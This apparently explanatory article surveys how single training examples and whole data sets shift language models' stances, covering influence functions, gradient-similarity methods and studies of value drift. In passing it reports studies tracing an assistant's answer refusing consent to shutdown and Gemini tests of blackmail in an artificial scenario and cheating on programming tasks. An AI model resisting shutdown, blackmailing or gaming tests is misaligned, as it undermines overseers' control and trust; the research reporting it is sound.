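# Which training examples change a language model's opinions and values

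## How the effect of one training example on a stance is measured

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or word fragment) in a text. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts text from the web, books and encyclopedias well. In post-training, they adjust the parameters further on a much smaller set of examples, mostly requests paired with answers they consider good. When people ask the finished model about immigration, diet or religion, its answers lean one way or another. Most of those leanings come from the training examples, and some examples contribute far more than others.

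Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour of the trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, distinguishes attribution by verbatim matching from attribution by gradients. Verbatim matching finds passages of training text that reappear word for word in a model's output. It is of little use for opinions, since an answer in favour of a carbon tax may not repeat a sentence from any training document. Gradient methods estimate how the behaviour would change if the training data changed. Researchers can measure that change directly with a fine-tuning ablation, in which they repeat the training with some examples removed, added or changed and compare the resulting models. Each repetition is slow and takes a lot of computation, so doing one per example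 is impractical unless the data set is very small. Gradient methods and ablations both first require a numerical measure of the model's stance.

### Turning a stance into a number

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) bases its measurements on the distinction between questions that call for judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and questions that call for a fact, such as what the current immigration rate is. A stance is the position (support, oppose or neutral) a model takes when it answers a question that calls for judgement. A value is the tendency behind a model's stances across many questions on one topic. For example, a model that argues for closing the border in one answer shows a stance against immigration, and if it leans the same way across fifty differently worded questions, it shows a value.

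To measure values, Bhatia and colleagues started from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. They sorted the usable questions into 11 topics and sampled 50 per topic. The model under study writes five answers to each question, with some randomness in the choice of words. OpenAI's GPT-4o then reads each answer and assigns a probability to each of the three labels, so a lukewarm endorsement might be scored as 0.7 support and 0.3 neutral. Averaging these probabilities over the five answers and then over the 50 questions gives three numbers for the topic, and the difference between those numbers at two points in training shows how far the value moved. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand and found 92% agreement. Judging free answers comes closest to measuring what a user would read, but GPT-4o's errors affect the result. Errors it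 makes equally often before and after training cancel out of the comparison, but errors that depend on writing style may not, because training changes style too.

Answers to survey questions with fixed options can be scored without a judge. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, use OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They compare two groups of respondents at a time, such as Democrats and Republicans, and keep only the questions on which the groups' majority answers differ. This is a workable definition of a contested question. The filter leaves 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

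Liu and colleagues compute an agreement score by dividing the number of questions on which the model picks the first group's majority answer by the number on which it picks either group's. If a model gives the Democratic majority's answer on 90 questions, the Republican majority's on 60 and neither on 50, its score is 90/150, or 0.6, because the last 50 don't count. A model that picks each group's answer equally often scores 0.5, even if it takes a firm stance on every question.

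Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, measure how probable a model finds prewritten answers, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. They wrote 50 items about animal welfare, each with a prompt and two answers. One answer reaches a conclusion in favour of the animals, while the other acknowledges the concern but concludes differently, for instance by accepting a trade-off. The preference score is the average log-probability per token of the first answer minus that of the second. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, scored +0.774 before any further training, which makes the tokens of the pro-animal answer about 2.2 times as probable on (geometric) average. The pro-animal answer already had the higher average log-probability on 48 of the 50 items. A count of such items therefore had almost no room to rise, so they relied on the continuous score.

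The researchers also wrote the two answers in nearly the same words. Perplexity, a common and easy-to-compute measure, records how well a model predicts a text but doesn't separate vocabulary from stance. A model that has just trained on a hundred passages about battery cages will predict the words "battery cage" better, whatever the passages argued. In the 50 items, the overlap in animal-welfare vocabulary between the two answers averages 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their lengths differ by little more than a token. This control makes the score less representative of ordinary use, because it compares two texts that the researchers wrote and the model might never produce either.

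### Reweighting one example

Post-training mostly takes one of two forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The loss on an example is the sum, over the tokens of the answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. Preference optimization trains on pairs of answers, or on rewards, to make preferred answers more likely. In direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, the loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen reference model. Both forms adjust the model's parameters in small steps using the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases.

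Suppose that a model with parameters θ has finished training on N examples. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z and J(θ) for the average loss over all N. In the ideal case the trained parameters, θ*, are those at which J is smallest. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to modern machine learning an idea that statisticians had developed decades earlier to study outliers. Instead of deleting an example and training again, one gives it a small extra weight ε and works out by calculus where the minimum moves. With the extra weight, training minimizes

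J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Call the new minimum θ(ε). The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term becomes H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The second term becomes ∇L(z, θ*), since whatever still carries a factor ε vanishes. Rearranging gives the shift in the parameters per unit of extra weight:

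dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

What matters here is the shift in behaviour. Let f(θ) be any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as the probability of a supportive answer. The chain rule then gives the influence function:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Reading the influence formula from right to left, the example's loss gradient gives the direction of a change to the parameters, the inverse Hessian rescales that change, and the product with ∇f keeps only the part along the gradient of the behaviour. A positive influence score predicts that giving the example more weight will raise f. Each example already has a weight of 1/N, so removing one means setting ε to −1/N, and the predicted change in f is −1/N times the influence.

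The Hessian measures how steeply the loss on the whole data set rises when the parameters move in a given direction. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. The same push from one example moves the parameters much further in directions that the other examples barely constrain than in directions they constrain tightly.

Since f must vary smoothly, the log-probability of a prepared answer can be used without modification. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to study refusals rather than stance. Its f is the average log-probability of suitable refusals to 300 questions that have no reliable answer. A judge's verdict on a free answer does not qualify, because the words of a sampled answer cannot change by an infinitesimal amount.

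Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, avoid this problem for harmful answers. They sample ten answers to each of 44 questions, have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 9, and subtract the mean score for that question. They use the results to weight the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities, so that answers the judge rates as harmful and answers it rates as harmless have weights of opposite sign. The weighted sum is used in place of ∇f. Subtracting the mean removes whatever all ten answers share, such as being advice or being in English. The same method would work just as well with a judge that scores stance.

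### Ten answers

Readers can check the formula by hand in a small case. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and answers one question. It answers "support" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and "oppose" otherwise. It is trained on ten answers, eight "support" and two "oppose", and the average loss is smallest at p = 0.8.

The loss on a "support" answer is −log p, with gradient −(1 − p), or −0.2. The loss on an "oppose" answer is −log(1 − p), with gradient p, or 0.8. The Hessian is p(1 − p) = 0.16. The behaviour of interest is p itself, whose gradient is also 0.16, so the Hessian and this gradient cancel, and the influence of an answer is minus its loss gradient. Removing one answer out of ten changes p by minus a tenth of that answer's influence.

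| | One "support" answer | One "oppose" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the trained model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Influence on p | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Predicted p after its removal | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Exact p after its removal | 7/9 ≈ 0.778 | 8/9 ≈ 0.889 |

The predictions are slightly off because a tenth of the data is not an infinitesimal amount, but they are close enough to show that the rarer answer has four times the influence of the common one. In this model, the size of an answer's gradient equals the probability the model gave to the opposite answer, so the less the model expects an answer, the more that answer changes the model. Koh and Liang find the same factor in the formula for logistic regression, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes, and note that it can let outliers dominate the parameters.

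A surprising example is one to which the model gave low probability before training on it, and the ten answers suggest that surprising examples should have the most effect. Two things limit that conclusion, even in this simple case. The first is that influence is measured per example. Eight answers with an influence of 0.2 each have the same total influence as two with 0.8 each, as they must at a minimum of the loss, where opposing influences balance. Each rare example can therefore have a large effect even if the majority of examples determines which stance the model ends up with.

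Surprise is defined relative to the model before it trains on the example, but the formula uses the gradient at the end of training. In the one-parameter model, the "oppose" answers remain improbable throughout training. A large network, however, can memorize an odd example so thoroughly that the example's final loss and gradient are close to zero. The formula then assigns the example little influence, even though it may have changed the model considerably earlier in training.

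### Large gradients that miss the behaviour

A single parameter can only be pushed towards the behaviour or away from it, but a model with billions of parameters can be pushed in many directions, most of which don't affect the behaviour. Two parameters are enough to show the difference. Suppose the gradient of the behaviour is (1, 0), so that the first parameter governs support for some policy and the second governs something else, such as the spelling of chemical names. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the Hessian is the identity matrix, which leaves every push unchanged.

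Example A is a technical passage that mildly favours the policy and is full of unfamiliar compounds. Its loss gradient is (−0.1, −3). Example B is a plain sentence in favour of the policy, with a loss gradient of (−0.5, −0.1). A is by far the more surprising text, and its gradient has a length of about 3.0, against 0.51 for B. But A's influence on support is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for B, because nearly all of A's gradient is in the second parameter.

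Whether surprise predicts influence in a real model therefore has to be measured. Paulo and colleagues tested whether a training example's loss predicts its effect on harmful behaviour and found that it predicted little.

Surprise is measured for one model and one text, so it is different from whether a question is contested, which depends on how groups of people answer it. Suppose that 90% of one group and 70% of another, equally large, support a measure. The question is not contested, because both majorities support the measure. But a model that has learned from both groups gives "oppose" a probability of 0.2, so an "oppose" answer surprises it as much as in the ten-answer example. If the figures are 55% and 45% instead, the majorities disagree and the question is contested, but neither answer surprises the model much because it gives each a probability of about 0.5.

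Text can also be surprising because it contains rare names, dialect or a false date, even if people don't disagree about it. Text is both surprising and contested when a model already leans strongly towards one group's answer and the new training data supply the other group's. An experiment that ranks examples by loss tests only surprise. To test whether examples are contested, researchers need evidence of how groups of people answer.

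### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided writing the matrix down by using an iterative procedure that repeatedly multiplies the Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient, and the procedure converges on the product that the formula requires. For large networks this can take thousands of iterations.

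Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that neural networks also break the assumptions behind the derivation. Many different settings of the parameters may fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and away from a minimum the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual fix is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near their final values, and to add a small constant λ, the damping term, to the curvature in every direction. The sum G + λI always has an inverse.

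The repair changes what the score measures. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) derives the damped estimate as the linearized solution to a different problem, in which training starts from the finished model and changes the weight of one example, with a penalty for any departure from the finished model's outputs and parameters. The score therefore measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example. It may miss an example that mattered early in training, for instance by leading the network to organize what it learns in one way when another was possible.

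Even G is far too large to invert directly. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, or EK-FAC. It first treats the network's layers as independent, so that each layer has its own block of the matrix. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its block would still have some 280 trillion entries. But the gradient of each weight is the product of one input to the layer and the gradient at one output. If inputs and output gradients vary independently, the block factors into two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients, and inverting these two is enough to invert the whole block.

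EK-FAC refines the older K-FAC method. It keeps the directions from K-FAC's factorization but re-measures from data how much the gradients vary along each one. Researchers do the compute-heavy steps only once per model. For each behaviour, they multiply ∇f by the approximate inverse once, and each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product.

EK-FAC made it practical to apply influence functions to large language models. Before 2023, the largest network they had been applied to had 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, in work from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied them to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They traced, among other behaviours, an answer in which an AI assistant does not consent to being shut down. The most influential passages for the smallest model only shared strings of words with the answer, such as "continue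 existing", while the top passage for the largest was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that a small fraction of the data accounted for most of the influence on a typical answer, although no single passage came close to determining it. The work covered only pretrained models, considered only the parameters in one type of layer, and searched a fraction of the training text. It measured influence on the probability of particular texts and did not measure stance.

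### Gradient similarity, TrackStar and MAGIC

The alternative to EK-FAC that needs the least compute leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. TracIn adds up their dot products at several points in training. Paulo and colleagues use the cosine similarity of the gradients at the end of training, after compressing the gradients for each part of the network with a 256-dimensional random projection. Their method ran substantially faster than EK-FAC and selected examples for removal almost as well.

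The cosine saves time, but it ignores the length of the gradients. This affects whether surprising examples rank highest, because surprise that only makes an example's gradient longer doesn't raise its cosine. For the two examples above, the cosines are 0.03 for A and 0.98 for B.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, compared two influence formulas on an image classifier. For each of 10,000 test images, they looked up the five most influential training images. With the ordinary influence function, these lists contained only 4,869 different images in total, and the trained model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.511. When they divided each score by a measure of the example's overall effect on the model, the total rose to about 26,430 images and the average probability to 0.928. Dividing the scores thus changed the lists from odd examples to typical ones.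 The undivided score is useful for estimating how one copy of an example changes the behaviour being studied, while the divided score is useful for finding examples whose effect is specific to that behaviour. Any claim that surprising examples matter most, or that they do not, therefore has to be reported with the formula used.

TrackStar belongs with the methods that discard length. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, designed it to search an entire pretraining corpus, in their case 365 million passages for a model of 8 billion parameters. For each passage TrackStar

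1. computes the gradient of the loss and divides every component by its typical size, so that a few outlying parameters do not swamp the rest;
2. compresses the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection;
3. scales down the directions in which gradients are generally large, including those that all the queries share because they follow the same template;
4. stretches or shrinks what remains to a length of one.

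The influence score is the dot product of two such vectors, one for the passage and one for the query. Chang and colleagues introduced the last step because passages with very large gradients otherwise ranked near the top for many unrelated queries. The compressed gradients can be computed once and reused for every later query.

Researchers tested TrackStar on factual statements. A keyword search found passages that state a given fact more reliably than TrackStar did, but the passages TrackStar retrieved did more to raise the probability that the model would produce the fact. Some of TrackStar's passages only reinforced common names or the usual type of answer. Opinions may well behave similarly, in which case the passage that argues most openly for a position may not be the one that changes the model's stance most.

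EK-FAC, the cosine and TrackStar all use gradients from near the end of training, whereas *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) goes back through the whole run. Each training update depends on the current parameters and on the weighted examples in the current batch. MAGIC starts from f at the last step and applies the chain rule backwards, one update at a time, adding up what each example's weight contributed at the steps where the example appeared. This gives the exact derivative of the behaviour with respect to every example's weight, without assuming that training reached a minimum or approximating the Hessian.

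Each behaviour needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, whereas the compute needed for EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of behaviours. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. Many standard procedures do not, and finding a variant that does can take work. The derivative is also specific to one training run, with its particular starting parameters and order of examples.

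### Retraining as the check

Each of these scores is a prediction about a model that nobody has trained yet, and training that model tests the prediction. Koh and Liang did this with a logistic regression model trained on handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the greatest estimated influence on one test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

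For larger models, researchers usually remove many examples at once. Ilyas and Engstrom drop a random 1% of the data, retrain, measure the behaviour, and repeat with other random subsets. They then compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured results, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 is the level expected from guessing. In a test on Gemma-2B, a small Google language model fine-tuned on instructions, the behaviour was the loss on general knowledge questions. MAGIC reached 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK, a related gradient method, did no better than chance. The comparison kept the starting parameters and data order fixed, so it tested predictions about one specific run, not the different run a developer would get by training afresh. MAGIC was also less accurate when they removed 20% of the data, because a derivative describes small changes.

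Chance variation between training runs can obscure an expected effect of a few percentage points. Paulo and colleagues therefore train 12 models for every filtered data set, combining four random initializations with three orders of the data, and compare them with models trained after an equally large share of examples was removed at random. Repeating pretraining even once would take too much compute, so Chang and colleagues take a single additional training step on a retrieved passage and record how much the probability of the target text rises. This tests the effect of adding an example at the end of training but does not measure the effect of leaving it out from the start.

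Many scores do badly on such tests. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports poor performance in most settings, and Luo and colleagues found that deleting or upweighting highly ranked examples did not reliably shift behaviour in the predicted direction. Some researchers rank examples without loss gradients, using how strongly each example activates an internal direction associated with a trait. Those rankings need the same test.

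A successful retraining test validates a method only for the behaviour that the researchers chose as f. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) ran MAGIC on a small model they had trained on Wikipedia passages, and its predictions ranked the retrained models in the correct order in all ten runs. MAGIC was estimating how well the model predicts the text of questions about animal welfare and about companies, and the researchers caution that this differs from what a chatbot would tell a user in conversation.

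## Ordinary instruction and preference data

Developers choose most post-training data to make a model follow instructions and write helpful answers, but such data can also change the model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues measured how much. They started from four open base models, which had only been pretrained: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3, a Chinese model family, with 4 and 8 billion. They trained these on widely used data sets and asked each model their 550 questions on 11 topics at regular intervals. They compared whole data sets and training methods and did not compute influence scores for single examples. To check GPT-4o's labels, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label 25,000 answers, and the two models agreed on 93%.

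### Drift magnitude and drift time

The drift magnitude of a stance is the change in its average probability on a topic over a training phase. If support rises from 0.50 to 0.65, its drift magnitude is +0.15. The probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition sum to one, so a rise in one means an equal combined fall in the other two.

Drift time is the fraction of the phase that passes before a stance first comes within the 95% confidence interval around the most extreme value it reaches in that phase. Suppose support peaks at 0.70 in a run of 6,000 steps, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.78. If support first reaches 0.62 at step 600, the drift time is 0.1. A short drift time can also mean that the stance hardly moved, because with 50 questions per topic the interval is fairly wide and such a stance lies inside it almost from the beginning.

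### WildChat and Alpaca

Bhatia and colleagues used two data sets for supervised fine-tuning. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, some of them political, and its English part supplied about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 instructions with answers, which an older OpenAI model had generated from 175 handwritten examples. The researchers retrieved the items that resembled one of their questions and had GPT-4o label their stances. It labelled 72.3% of the relevant WildChat items neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca items supportive.

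The trained models leaned the same way as their data. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38 and lowered that of an opposing answer by 0.26 and a supportive one by 0.12. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and left that of a neutral answer almost unchanged.

The drift of 0.38 on WildChat had a drift time of 0.09. Bhatia and colleagues saved only about a dozen checkpoints per run, so they could not have seen a change any earlier. By that point the model had trained on about 64,000 conversations, a quarter of the data set.

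WildChat raised neutrality by 0.10 to 0.76 across all four models and all 11 topics. Alpaca's effect was less consistent. It raised support for immigration by 0.13 in the larger Llama model, but by only 0.07 and 0.01 in the two Qwen models.

A neutral label covers answers that avoid taking a stance or that weigh both sides, and much of the WildChat shift looks like avoidance. When asked whether to close the gates and stop immigration, the Qwen3-4B base model answered no and praised what immigrants contribute. After training on WildChat, it first said that as an AI it had no personal opinions, then listed arguments for each side. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers in WildChat and tended to avoid taking sides.

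A base model that answers outright presumably gives such a disclaimer a low probability at first. The result is therefore consistent with surprising examples having the most effect, but it is weak evidence because WildChat is more than five times the size of Alpaca, the two datasets differ in many other ways, and Bhatia and colleagues did not measure how the loss on individual examples related to the shift. A disclaimer repeated in thousands of answers is also easy to learn, so it stops being surprising early in training.

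### Why preference pairs changed less

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training on preference pairs. UltraFeedback contains answers rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions. HH-RLHF contains pairs in which raters chose the more helpful or less harmful answer. They used 60,908 pairs from each and compared three algorithms:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate reward model to predict raters' choices. The language model then writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model.
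- DPO trains on the pairs directly, with the SFT model as its frozen reference.
- Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also trains on the pairs directly but has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and pushes the preferred one to lead by a set margin.

They attribute the small shifts that followed to a small value gap, which is the difference in stance between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. In UltraFeedback, the two answers often take the same stance but differ in style or tone.

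The DPO gradient makes the reasoning concrete. Write y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the rejected one, π for the model's probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's. DPO computes a margin

m = β [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))],

where β is a constant that the developer sets. The loss is −log σ(m), with σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient is

∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)].

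If both answers favour immigration and differ only in tone, both gradients in the brackets contain a similar push towards supporting immigration, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that push.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of ordinary preference data as "minimal to no value drift". That description fits their results for abortion, the topic they plot. Training on WildChat had raised Llama-3-3B's neutrality on abortion by 0.73, and training on UltraFeedback then lowered it by 0.05 with PPO, 0.13 with DPO and 0.10 with SimPO. The description doesn't fit climate change well, because WildChat had raised neutrality by 0.25 and SimPO then lowered it by 0.24 while raising support by 0.27. They also write that DPO caused slightly more change than the other algorithms, but in their table SimPO has the largest shift in support on all three topics and DPO has the smallest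 on two.

### Pairs with opposite answers

To test the value gap, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs of answers that take opposite sides. They collected prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, answer each prompt twice, once as a firm supporter and once as a firm opponent. For example, the supportive answer to "What can we do to fight climate change?" lists strategies, while the opposing answer warns of job losses and higher living costs. They labeled the supportive answer as preferred in one condition and the opposing answer in the other.

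The table gives the drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic and algorithm | Change in support, UltraFeedback | Change in support, supportive answers preferred | Change in opposition, opposing answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, PPO | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Abortion, DPO | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion, SimPO | +0.11 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
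| Immigration, DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Climate change, PPO | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Climate change, DPO | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Climate change, SimPO | +0.27 | +0.24 | +0.02 |

The evidence from DPO supports the explanation well. Swapping the labels reverses the direction in which the model moves, even though the prompts and the wording of the answers stay the same. But with PPO, the pairs with a wide gap moved support less than UltraFeedback did on all three topics, and with SimPO they moved it more than UltraFeedback only on abortion.

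In Bhatia and colleagues' full results, the model's opposition to immigration rose by 0.46 and its support fell by 0.06 after DPO training towards answers against immigration. Their discussion of DPO instead gives the 0.46 as a change in support, which would mean that this training made the model more favourable to immigration.

The synthetic pairs differ from UltraFeedback in topic and size as well as in the value gap. All 9,453 synthetic pairs concern the 11 topics, whereas UltraFeedback covers requests of every kind, so some of DPO's larger shifts may come from having more relevant examples. Training on pairs of two supportive answers to the same prompts would have separated this effect from that of the value gap. The synthetic set is also less than a sixth of the size, so with three passes through each set, the models received far fewer updates from it. That may be why PPO and SimPO,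 which used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, changed the models so little on this set. DPO's learning rate was 20 times higher, at 10⁻⁵.

The learning rates also make it hard to attribute the differences in shifts to the algorithms themselves. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for diverging from the SFT model, and they found larger shifts when they weakened the penalty. They suspected that SimPO's margin kept its shifts modest, but varying the margin made little difference.

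PPO was also unstable from some starting points. When the SFT model had been trained on Alpaca, PPO that favored opposing answers raised opposition on all 11 topics, by 0.16 to 0.54. The increase was larger than DPO's on eight of them. The paper reports identical magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B in this setting, so the figures are presumably wrong for at least one of them.

The results for racism suggest a problem with the labels. Training Llama-3-3B with DPO to prefer answers that oppose racism raised its measured "support" for racism by 0.18, while training it to prefer answers that support racism lowered this measure by 0.07. GPT-4o may have counted support for fighting racism as support for racism.

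### Improbable stances and DPO's β

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already favours and only partly instils others. This fits Qwen3-4B better than Llama-3-3B. After SFT on WildChat, DPO favouring supportive answers moved Qwen3-4B further than DPO favouring opposing answers on nine of the 11 topics, but the same was true of Llama-3-3B on only five.

They attribute the pattern to the gradient, which they think is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. The formula does not support this. When DPO begins, the model and its reference are identical, so m is zero and every pair has the same weight, β/2, however probable its answers are.

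The same pattern can arise even when the gradient is equally strong for likely and unlikely answers. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and training adds 2 to the log-odds of the preferred one. A starting probability of 0.40 rises to 0.83, but one of 0.05 rises to only 0.28, so the model would still usually choose the other answer. In the ten-answer example of supervised training, by contrast, an improbable answer had the larger gradient. Whether surprise increases an example's effect therefore depends partly on the loss function.

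The paper's account of β also conflicts with the usual one. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β keeps the model closer to its reference, so DPO changes it less. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents DPO as maximizing reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference, so a larger β penalizes movement more. *DPO Trainer*, a guide to the TRL software library that Bhatia and colleagues used, likewise states that a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference.

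With a smaller β, the model must move further from its reference to reach the same margin between the preferred and rejected answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, an answer's implied reward is β times the log-ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the reference. The margin is the difference between the two answers' rewards. At a margin of 2, the loss treats the preferred answer as 88% likely to win the comparison. Reaching that margin takes a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios if β is 0.1, the value Bhatia and colleagues used, but only 4 if β is 0.5.

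They report that an ablation confirmed their account. A short run could produce that result because β also multiplies the gradient, so a small value can slow training, although common optimizers such as Adam cancel much of this effect by rescaling gradients. Their finding for PPO, that a large β holds the model near its reference, agrees with the usual reading. Lowering β in DPO to protect a model's stances would probably loosen the constraint that keeps the model near its reference.

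### Political content in whole corpora

Bhatia and colleagues left pretraining data out of their study. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined pretraining and post-training data for OLMo 3, and only pretraining data for Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these open models because the models' training data do not overlap. They took about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each data set and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

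Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining corpora, 6.3 in OLMo's SFT data and 4.5 in its preference data. Only 5.4% of the pretraining samples, on average, and 2.5% of the post-training ones had a political leaning. In a test against human labels, the classifiers missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles, so the true imbalance may be larger.

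Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They gave each model 72 versions of each statement, sampled 30 answers to each version, and combined the results into a score between −1 and 1 for each of eight policy issues. They scored the training data on the same issues as (S − O)/(S + O), where S and O are the numbers of documents that support and oppose the policy.

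The correlation between the eight model scores and the eight data scores averaged 0.88. The lowest was 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers and whose confidence interval includes zero, and the highest was 0.96 for OLMo after SFT. The models tend to favour the policies that their training text favours, but these correlations don't establish that the text caused it, and Ceron and colleagues call the link associative.

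The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96, so Falcon's stances would probably match OLMo's corpus almost as well as Falcon's own. The correlation between a model's stances and its corpus therefore cannot separate the effect of that particular corpus from the effect of whatever English web text has in common. Some of the issues also have left-wing labels, such as expanded social welfare, and others have right-wing labels, such as restrictive migration policy. As a result, any left-leaning model will tend to correlate with any left-leaning corpus, even if it learned its stances elsewhere.

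Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base models on WildChat and on Alpaca, and the resulting models expressed different stances. This is causal evidence about the effect of whole data sets, but it is less precise than controlled mixtures of opposing opinions can provide, because WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways besides stance.

The two studies also seem to disagree about when stances form. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo's base model already leaned in the same directions as its post-trained versions, and they conclude that pretraining aligns the model's leanings with those of its data. But OLMo's SFT data lean the same way as its pretraining data, so their results can't tell us whether SFT can override pretraining. In the other study, WildChat's answers on abortion differed sharply from the base model's, and SFT on WildChat changed the model's stance a great deal.

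### Gemini after supervised fine-tuning

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 Google DeepMind post by Josh Engels and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in commercial models. They trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on only Gemini's SFT data. The resulting models scored much like the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning, on tests of dilemmas that invite misaligned choices, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task.

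This is further evidence that training after SFT may change little, but it concerns safety behaviour rather than opinions. None of the tests measured stance on political or moral questions, and the researchers do not apply their conclusion to other model families. They also did not vary the preference data, so the result does not bear on the value gap. One reader of Google DeepMind's post asked how the models scored before SFT, which is needed to separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. Another suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety might simply be weak.

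A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, investigates which SFT examples are responsible. The researchers trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. The trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but seldom did when the answers were OLMo's originals, which other models had written.

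They then selected the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with the original answers removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same contrast for blackmail in an artificial scenario, using 540 prompts that led to role-play.

If many different subsets of the data are each enough to produce a trait, removing any one example changes almost nothing, so every example gets a low influence score even though the data as a whole cause the trait. WildChat may produce neutrality in this way, since the same disclaimer recurs across topics. This could be tested by training one model with the neutral answers replaced by answers that take a position, and another with the neutral answers deleted.

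## Survey questions on which groups disagree

Liu and colleagues trained models on their contested OpinionQA questions, which divide Democrats from Republicans, college graduates from people with at most a high school education, or evangelical Protestants from everyone else. To isolate the effect of stance, they kept the prompts the same and changed only the answers.

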